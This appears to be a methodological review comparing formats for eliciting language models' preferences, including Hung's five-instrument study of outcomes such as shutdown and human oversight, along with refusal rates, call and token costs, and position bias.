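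Gilg and colleagues' method could also test whether choices and ratings share at least part of their mechanism. The two formats would if pushing the model along a direction found from its choices also shifted its ratings of the same tasks. That result would not settle whether the mechanism involves anything like pleasure.

Williams's objection does not weaken the correlation of 0.47 as evidence about how the formats order conversations, because two formats can rank conversations alike whether the ranking comes from feelings, beliefs or a role. The objection matters when someone uses the agreement to argue that the numbers measure happiness.

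### Five instruments and 15 outcomes

Hung varied only the instrument. The 15 outcomes he chose concern a model's own situation, including shutdown, deletion of its weights, human oversight, repetitive work, free time and memory across conversations. The eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered through all five instruments, five times each.

| Instrument | What the model does | Resulting score |
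|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Chooses between two described states | Thurstonian utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it will choose | Thurstonian utility |
| Quantitative ramp | Collects points while a cost, graded in numbers, rises | Level at which it stops |
| Qualitative ramp | Does the same with a cost graded in words | Level at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |

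Hung oriented all the scores so that a higher number means more willingness to accept the outcome. Because the instruments use different units, he also rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same mean and spread. Rescaling preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative distances between them. He analysed the rescaled scores with generalisability theory.

The decomposition covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the method requires a score in every cell and the other three models were missing too many.

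| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the order that all models and instruments share | 0.188 | 17.9% |
| Model by outcome: a model's own departures from that order, stable across instruments | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| Instrument by outcome: shifts that an instrument causes in all models | 0.312 | 29.7% |
| Model by instrument by outcome: shifts specific to one model on one instrument | 0.196 | 18.6% |
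| Differences between repetitions | 0.328 | 31.1% |

The remaining components are zero only because rescaling removes them. A model that rated every outcome as good and one that rated every outcome as bad would look the same if they ranked the outcomes in the same order.

Hung's main result compares the two parts that distinguish one model from another:

0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) = 0.876, using the unrounded variances.

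So 87.6% of what appears to be specific to a model changes with the instrument. Because noise alone would push this figure above zero, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which all five instruments measured one fixed profile per model. The figure averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise of that kind cannot explain the result. In the real data, the figure stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed individual instruments, individual models or a group of four doubtful outcomes.

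### How much of a profile would reappear

From the same variances, Hung calculates a generalisability coefficient of

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.348

for five instruments with five repetitions each. For one instrument and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.051. Hung concludes that a study with a single instrument reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. Repetition helps little. Doubling the repetitions would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

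These coefficients concern only differences between models and leave out the order that the models share, which is almost seven times as large as the stable differences. The five models' average profiles correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, so the models differ little from one another.

For a researcher who wants to know how one model orders the outcomes, the shared order is part of the answer. The shifts that an instrument causes in all models are then part of the error. Hung's variances give

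(0.188 + 0.028) / (0.188 + 0.028 + (0.312 + 0.196)/5 + 0.328/25) = 0.65

for his full design, and 0.21 for one instrument and one repetition. A single instrument is still a poor guide to what another would show, but it reproduces about a fifth of the variance in a model's order, rather than a twentieth.

Both calculations treat the five instruments as a random sample of all possible ones, which is doubtful because four of them form two closely related pairs. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the quantitative ramp and at −0.29 with the qualitative one. Adding more variants of one prompt would raise the average agreement without testing anything new.

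Hung computed these correlations from profiles averaged over all eight models. Each correlation uses only 15 outcomes, so if we treat the outcomes as a sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The value of −0.29 is also compatible with no relationship or a weak positive one. We can be much more confident in the near-perfect agreement within pairs of instruments than in the exact size of the disagreement between pairs.

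The negative sign could be a mistake. Both negative correlations in the study involve the qualitative ramp. Its source describes only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones. He checked the direction of the scores before collecting the data but does not completely rule out that it is wrong. Such an error would not change the correlation of 0.01 with the other ramp.

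### What changed besides the format

Hung's instruments differ in their questions as well as in the kind of answer they require. The forced-choice prompt has the model pick the state it prefers. A ramp instructs the model to collect as many points as possible, then attaches a penalty to one option and increases it. A model that takes instructions literally might keep collecting points however large the penalty gets, while another might treat the penalty as a reason to stop. The switch point therefore depends on how the model weighs an outcome against an instruction, which a choice between two states does not involve.

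The outcomes also differed somewhat between instruments. For most outcomes, the ramp varies the intensity of the downside, but for four it varies probability, delay, duration or number. Removing those four lowered the instrument's share from 0.876 to 0.777, the largest change in any of Hung's checks.

The exchange-rate instrument has a different weakness. Gemini answered exactly zero 96% of the time, yet its answers stayed in the decomposition. Rescaling an almost constant profile gives it the same spread as a full set of preferences, so a few stray answers can look like strong disagreement with the other instruments. The main result does not depend on this, since the share attributed to the instrument stayed above 0.8 whichever instrument Hung left out.

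His study thus shows that utilities from choices do not predict stopping points in a points game, but it cannot show how choices relate to rankings, best–worst choices or ratings. Some or all of the 87.6% may come from the question asked rather than the answer format.

### Outcomes that separate the models

For each outcome, Hung also calculated a coefficient that measures how consistently the instruments place the models in the same order. The coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for criticism, 0.75 for the properties of a successor model and 0.62 for engaging work. The other 11 outcomes fell below 0.5, and four of these were at zero: deletion of weights, reduced computing power, the ability to leave a distressing conversation and memory across conversations.

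A coefficient would be zero if all the models had equally strong preferences about an outcome, so a zero does not show that they are indifferent. For deletion of weights, the models did differ, but their differences changed with the instrument. The component measuring that change was 0.68, the largest for any outcome. All these coefficients are imprecise because there were only five models, so the contrast between 0.89 and zero is more informative than the exact ranking in between.

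### Who refused, and when

Hung classified every response before scoring it. Five models gave usable answers at least 98% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers 63% of the time and refused 18% of prompts outright. Hermes 3, a model built on Llama, gave usable answers 37% of the time, mainly because its other answers were malformed or hit the length limit.

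The share of usable answers also depended on the instrument. Across all models, 92.3% of answers to the qualitative ramp were usable, but only 71.9% of answers to the exchange-rate question, which models refused to answer 8.6% of the time. Claude's answer was zero on every exchange-rate question that could be scored, so its profile on that instrument was flat and could not be rescaled. This was one reason it was excluded from the decomposition.

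A zero or a refusal might express a view, such as that one should not put a price on shutdown. If so, analysing only the models that answer everything describes the more compliant ones. Most of the gaps in STONIC look instead like layout failures. In both studies, though, a model can drop out of the comparison because of one format even if it answers another without difficulty. Similarly, when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral replies, those replies removed pairs from the analysis.

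### Other comparisons

Tagliabue and Dung compared methods that differ even more: what models said they preferred and what the models did in a virtual environment. They found robust correlations, but only in certain models and more clearly under some conditions than others. Rewording alone can also produce disagreement, as it did in their wellbeing questionnaire, and this can be mistaken for an effect of format.

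Rankings can also differ when the format stays the same. In *Mind the Gap*, abstract questions and dilemmas produced different rankings of values for some models, even when both used forced choice.

The comparisons that involve money are of limited help here because Alexander and Kling's two estimates came from the same yes/no votes, and Ford and colleagues' models named prices on behalf of travellers and tenants.

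Format comparisons that include rankings and best–worst choices have models judge texts or facts, such as Zhao and colleagues' exam questions and Bagdon and colleagues' tweets. The tweet study suggests that best–worst choices may be closer to pairwise choices than to ratings, but judgments of tweets can be checked against a human standard, which doesn't exist for a language model's own preferences.

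### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results on one scale to make their spread easier to see. The last column uses the normal approximation from above, except for STONIC, where it shows the hit rate with each tie counted as half a hit.

| Comparison | Reported result | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice and self-prediction, Hung | r = 0.99 | 95% |
| Two ramps, Hung | r = 0.86 | 83% |
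| Ratings and choices, Chetvergov and colleagues | Effect of 0.228 | 73% |
| Ratings and comparisons of experiences, Center for AI Safety | r = 0.47 | 66% |
| Forced choice and quantitative ramp, Hung | r = 0.01 | 50% |
| Forced choice and qualitative ramp, Hung | r = −0.29 | 41% |

The similarity of the questions explains much of this order. Predicting a choice is almost the same task as making it. The two ramps use the same instructions and differ in whether they describe the cost in numbers or words. Rating and choice questions cover the same property, such as happiness or endorsement, but differ in the form of the answer and the number of items shown. Forced choice and the ramps have little in common beyond the name of the outcome.

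Small differences between rows mean less. Averaging over eight models removes noise from Hung's correlations, while the 0.47 is an average of correlations computed separately for each model, so each includes that model's noise. The STONIC figure covers only the ten configurations that met every criterion. Including the other seven lowers it to 70%, close to the 66% for experiences.

The correlation also depends on the choice of items. Ren and colleagues' conversations range from warm personal reflection to attempts to make the model break its rules, and almost any method should distinguish between those. A set of only mildly pleasant tasks would probably give a lower correlation, because the same amount of noise would reverse more pairs. Chetvergov and colleagues' results would support this if ValuePortrait's responses are closer together than those in the other collections.

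The 87.6% figure does not belong in the table because it describes how far the differences between models depend on the instrument, whereas the table describes how similarly two formats order the items. Formats can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in the other, so Hung's result and STONIC's can both be right.

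## What each format costs and how much an answer tells

Each format needs its own prompts, and the number varies widely. For 50 outcomes, rating each one once takes 50 prompts. Pairwise choice takes 1,225, or 2,450 if each pair is shown in both orders. Best–worst scaling takes 75 to 100 prompts with four outcomes in each, based on Kiritchenko and Mohammad's figure of 1.5 to 2 sets per item. Ranking takes one prompt if the model orders all 50 outcomes at once. Splitting them into five lists of ten takes five prompts, or 15 for three rounds with the lists reshuffled.

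Companies charge by the token, so the cost of a prompt depends on the number of input and output tokens, as *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The number of output tokens depends mostly on reasoning. In the experiments of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a model answers in a single token when reasoning is off and writes many tokens before its answer when reasoning is on. The table assumes 60 tokens of instructions per prompt, 20 tokens per outcome and, with reasoning on, 200 tokens of reasoning for each outcome shown. It leaves out the few tokens of the answer itself.

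| Format | Prompts, once | Prompts, ten times | Input tokens, ten times | Reasoning tokens, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 50 | 500 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Pairs, one order | 1,225 | 12,250 | 1.2 million | 4.9 million |
| Pairs, both orders | 2,450 | 24,500 | 2.5 million | 9.8 million |
| Best–worst, 100 sets of four | 100 | 1,000 | 140,000 | 800,000 |
| Ranking, 15 lists of ten | 15 | 150 | 39,000 | 300,000 |
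| Ranking, one list of 50 | 1 | 10 | 10,600 | 100,000 |

These figures are for one-line outcomes. If each outcome were a 3,000-token conversation transcript, the instructions would add few tokens by comparison, and a single ranking prompt would take 150,000 tokens.

### Bits per answer

In information theory, one bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both replies are equally likely. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂(k) bits.

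| Answer | Possible values | Upper bound in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of two | 2 | 1 |
| One of four | 4 | 2 |
| Seven-point rating | 7 | 2.8 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 |

Fifty outcomes have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so identifying one order takes about 214 bits. Fifty seven-point ratings carry at most 140 bits, too few to specify a full order, so they must leave ties. The 1,225 pairs could carry 1,225 bits, far more than an order needs. Some of the surplus is useful because it lets a researcher look for cycles.

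A researcher who only wants the order can choose each pair based on earlier answers. Inserting the outcomes one at a time into a sorted list by binary search takes at most 237 comparisons if the model never contradicts itself. Fixing the pairs in advance is much less efficient because, without noise, only a direct comparison can separate two neighbours in the order, and nobody knows beforehand which outcomes are neighbours. *Just Sort It!* (2015) cites results suggesting that the number of comparisons a fixed design needs grows with the square of the number of items, and reports substantial gains from adaptive selection.

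### Why most answers carry less

An answer gives the maximum information only if every reply was equally likely beforehand and the model answers without noise. If earlier answers imply that the model will choose A over B 95% of the time, asking it to choose between them gives at most 0.29 bits.

Noise also reduces the information in each answer. Suppose the researcher has no idea whether the model prefers A or B, but knows that it picks its preferred task 73% of the time. One answer then gives 0.16 bits of information about which task it prefers. If half of all replies go to a fixed letter regardless of the options, the figure drops to 0.05 bits, even when the researcher knows which letter it is.

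Under the Bradley–Terry model, the precision that an answer adds to the estimated utility gap between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that splits 95 to 5. A few answers are enough to order a lopsided pair, but each adds little precision to the estimated gap. This is one reason to concentrate on close pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

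Ratings lose information when they cluster. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) had a language model rate features of chatbot exchanges from 0 to 10. Without an instruction to spread them out, the ratings clustered between 5 and 7. Using only three of the eleven values reduces the most information a rating can carry from 3.5 bits to 1.6. Still, rating took only 2,400 calls, while pairwise comparison of the same features took 32,000.

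Neutral replies can shrink a data set too. On the abstract questions in *Mind the Gap*, the lowest rate of neutral replies for any model was 48%. At that rate, 1,000 calls leave 520 answers for ranking the values.

### Repeating a biased prompt

Repetition reduces random error but not position bias. For example, a model might pick whichever option comes first in half its replies and choose A over B in 73% of the rest. If B always comes first, the model chooses A in 37% of all replies. The standard error of that share is 15 percentage points after 10 repetitions and 1.5 points after 1,000. Two calls, one in each order, would be more useful than the extra 990, which make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model prefers B.

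Asking in both orders doesn't reveal a model's preference if the model always picks the same letter. On one dilemma in Won and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws for each order, so those 40 calls contain no information about its values. Researchers can check for this without further calls if they keep separate counts for each order. The check needs a chance baseline, because with 20 draws per order, a model choosing by coin toss would pick the same letter more than half the time in both orders on 34% of items.

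### The education study's 102,960 calls

Autenrieth's study of GPT-5.1 used a complete pairwise design. Its 144 classroom scenarios form 10,296 pairs, and making ten calls per pair, five in each order, required 102,960 calls for one model in one language.

GPT-5.1 chose the same scenario all ten times in 7,606 pairs, or 73.9%, so many of the calls repeated a question without changing the answer. If Autenrieth had first asked about every pair once in each order and continued only where the two answers disagreed, the unanimous pairs would have needed two calls each instead of ten. That would have saved at least 60,848 calls, or 59% of the total, but left less certainty about the strength of each preference. Ten matching answers would occur less than 5% of the time if the true probability of choosing that scenario were below 0.74. By the same reasoning, two matching answers only rule out probabilities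 below 0.22.

Another 1,018 pairs, or 9.9%, split exactly five to five. These even splits are too common to come from random choice alone, though Autenrieth reads them as indifference. Random choice would split ten calls six to four or seven to three about 2.6 times as often as five to five, so about 26% of pairs should have had those uneven splits. Only about 11% did. More than half of the even splits therefore probably come from pairs in which the answer depended on the order of the options, as happens when a model picks the same letter after the options are swapped. Tabulating the ten calls for each pair by order could settle this.

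Researchers can also skip most pairs. DiGiuseppe and Flynn, whose work *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replicates, had language models compare each of 1,402 survey answers with 20 others chosen at random. That made 28,040 pairs out of a possible 982,101. With the same rule, Autenrieth would have needed 2,880 pairs and 28,800 calls.

### How a language model differs from a survey panel

People get tired, and their ratings become less consistent over time. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad had the same workers rate 180 terms twice, 37% of the repeated ratings differed, and the inconsistency grew with the time between them. A language model that receives each prompt in a fresh context has no memory of earlier prompts, so its answers don't get worse over a long series of calls.

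Calls are also cheap and fast. Bagdon and colleagues paid €125 for experiments that included about 200,000 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hung made 11,528 calls to eight models in 102 minutes. At that pace, the education study would take about 15 hours. But a thousand answers from one model still come from one respondent. Bagdon and colleagues did not consider three runs of the same prompt equivalent to three annotators, so they used their extra calls on new sets of tweets.

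Models are less reliable when they have to order a long list in a single call. *SortBench* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini on sorting lists. The models did not differ significantly on lists of up to 8 items, but differences appeared at 16. As lists grew longer, the models produced more invalid output, departed more from the original items and sorted less accurately. Current models can presumably handle longer lists, but a study of preferences has no correct answers that would show when a list is too long. Very long items can also exceed what a model can read at once. *Likert or Not* (2025) explains that a program then has to rank them in smaller groups and combine the results with a sorting algorithm.

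Token probabilities can sometimes replace repeated sampling in pairwise comparisons as well as ratings, and *Judging It, Washing It* used them for both. Estimating a probability of 0.73 to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 80 sampled answers, while one call that returns the probabilities gives the exact figure for that prompt. The researcher would still need to present each pair in both orders, so 50 outcomes would take 2,450 calls instead of 24,500.

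This works only if the model answers without reasoning first, because otherwise the probabilities depend on the reasoning in that particular run. Some models can't be run without reasoning. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned an error whenever Hung tried to switch it off.

### Accuracy at equal cost

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that, with human annotators, best–worst scaling's lead over ratings was largest with five or fewer answers per term, but they counted a question with four items the same as a question with one. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, adjust for length by counting a list of ten as five pairwise calls. Five is too high for one-line outcomes, where the shared instructions keep the ratio at 2.6 under the assumptions above, but about right for long texts.

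Haak and Schaer simulated 1,000 texts with known scores. Twenty-four rounds of pairwise comparison took 12,000 calls and gave a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true order. Three rounds of ranking lists of ten took the equivalent of 1,500 calls and gave 0.93. The lists did worse for the same number of pairwise results, but needed far fewer calls to produce them. The simulated noise depended on how far apart two texts were, and Haak and Schaer describe no additional errors for longer lists, so the simulation overstates how well ranking performs if models become less accurate towards the end of a list.

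They then had GPT-5 nano judge 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased. On a score that balances the two kinds of error, where 1 is perfect, lists reached 0.784 and pairs 0.790. The larger GPT-5 mini scored 0.808 with lists and 0.792 when it judged each sentence separately. Three rounds of lists used the equivalent of 1.5 pairwise calls per sentence, while judging a sentence alone takes one shorter call. Lists therefore have a large advantage over pairs but only a small one over ratings, and they needed more computation than ratings to get it.

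The same problem affects DiGiuseppe and Flynn's finding that pairwise scales agree more closely across models than 0-to-10 ratings do, because they used 20 comparisons for every rating. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) simulated equal budgets and found that comparisons alone, ratings alone and a mixture recovered the true scores almost equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. Bagdon and colleagues' study of tweets provides the clearest evidence against comparing every pair. Doing so for 200 tweets took about six times as many answers as best–worst scaling needed for a set of 1,500 or more, and the resulting scores matched the human scores no better.

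All of this evidence comes from simulations or from judgments of texts. A model could make larger errors on long lists of its own preferences, so the evidence supports avoiding complete pairwise designs more firmly than it supports any one replacement.

### What 1,000 calls can buy

Suppose a researcher has 50 outcomes and 1,000 calls to one model, and can't read token probabilities. The table shows one sensible way to use the calls in each format.

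| Format | Use of the calls | Check that has to go |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 50 outcomes, 4 wordings, 5 repetitions | Cycles |
| Pairwise choice | 500 pairs, 2 orders, no repetition | Wording, and noise within a pair |
| One of four | 250 sets, 4 rotations | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Best–worst | 200 sets in 4 rotations, and 25 sets in 4 rotations with "best" and "worst" in separate prompts | Wording |
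| Ranking | 5 lists of ten, 50 shuffles, 2 directions, 2 wordings | Agreement with choices made outside a list |

Ratings allow the most repetition. With the noise in the running example, 20 answers per outcome give a mean rating with a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3 points, and comparing the four wordings shows whether the scale shifts. Ratings can't reveal a cycle, however many calls are made, because the model never compares two outcomes.

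Pairwise choice is the hardest format to fit within the call budget. Each outcome appears in 20 pairs and so in 40 answers. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15, each utility has a standard error of about 0.4, on a scale where an outcome 1 unit above another is chosen over it 73% of the time. That is precise enough to separate the top of the list from the middle, but not close neighbours. Only about 1,300 of the 19,600 triples have all three of their pairs in the design. Each pair is asked only once in each order, so if the two answers differ, the cause could be noise or position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses every pair in four wordings and both orders, which would take 9,800 calls here before any repetition.

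Choosing the best of four outcomes gives good estimates for the favourites but poor ones for outcomes that are rarely chosen. Best–worst choice gives good estimates at both ends from the same sets. Each outcome appears in 16 of the 200 main sets, and a careful design can make almost every pair of outcomes appear together once. The other 200 calls test whether "worst" choices mirror "best" choices, but they are only enough to detect a large mismatch, not to fit separate utilities.

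Counting calls understates the compute that rankings use. The 1,000 lists use 260,000 input tokens, compared with 100,000 for the pairs, and five times as many reasoning tokens when reasoning is on. At Haak and Schaer's rate, the budget covers only 200 lists, or 40 appearances per outcome, which is still enough to compare the two directions over ten shuffles in each wording.

Dividing the budget among formats is often better than spending it all on one, because Hung gained much more from new instruments than from repetitions. The order of the calls also matters if the money might run out. Hung completed one full repetition of every combination before starting the next, so stopping early would have meant fewer repetitions but no missing combinations.
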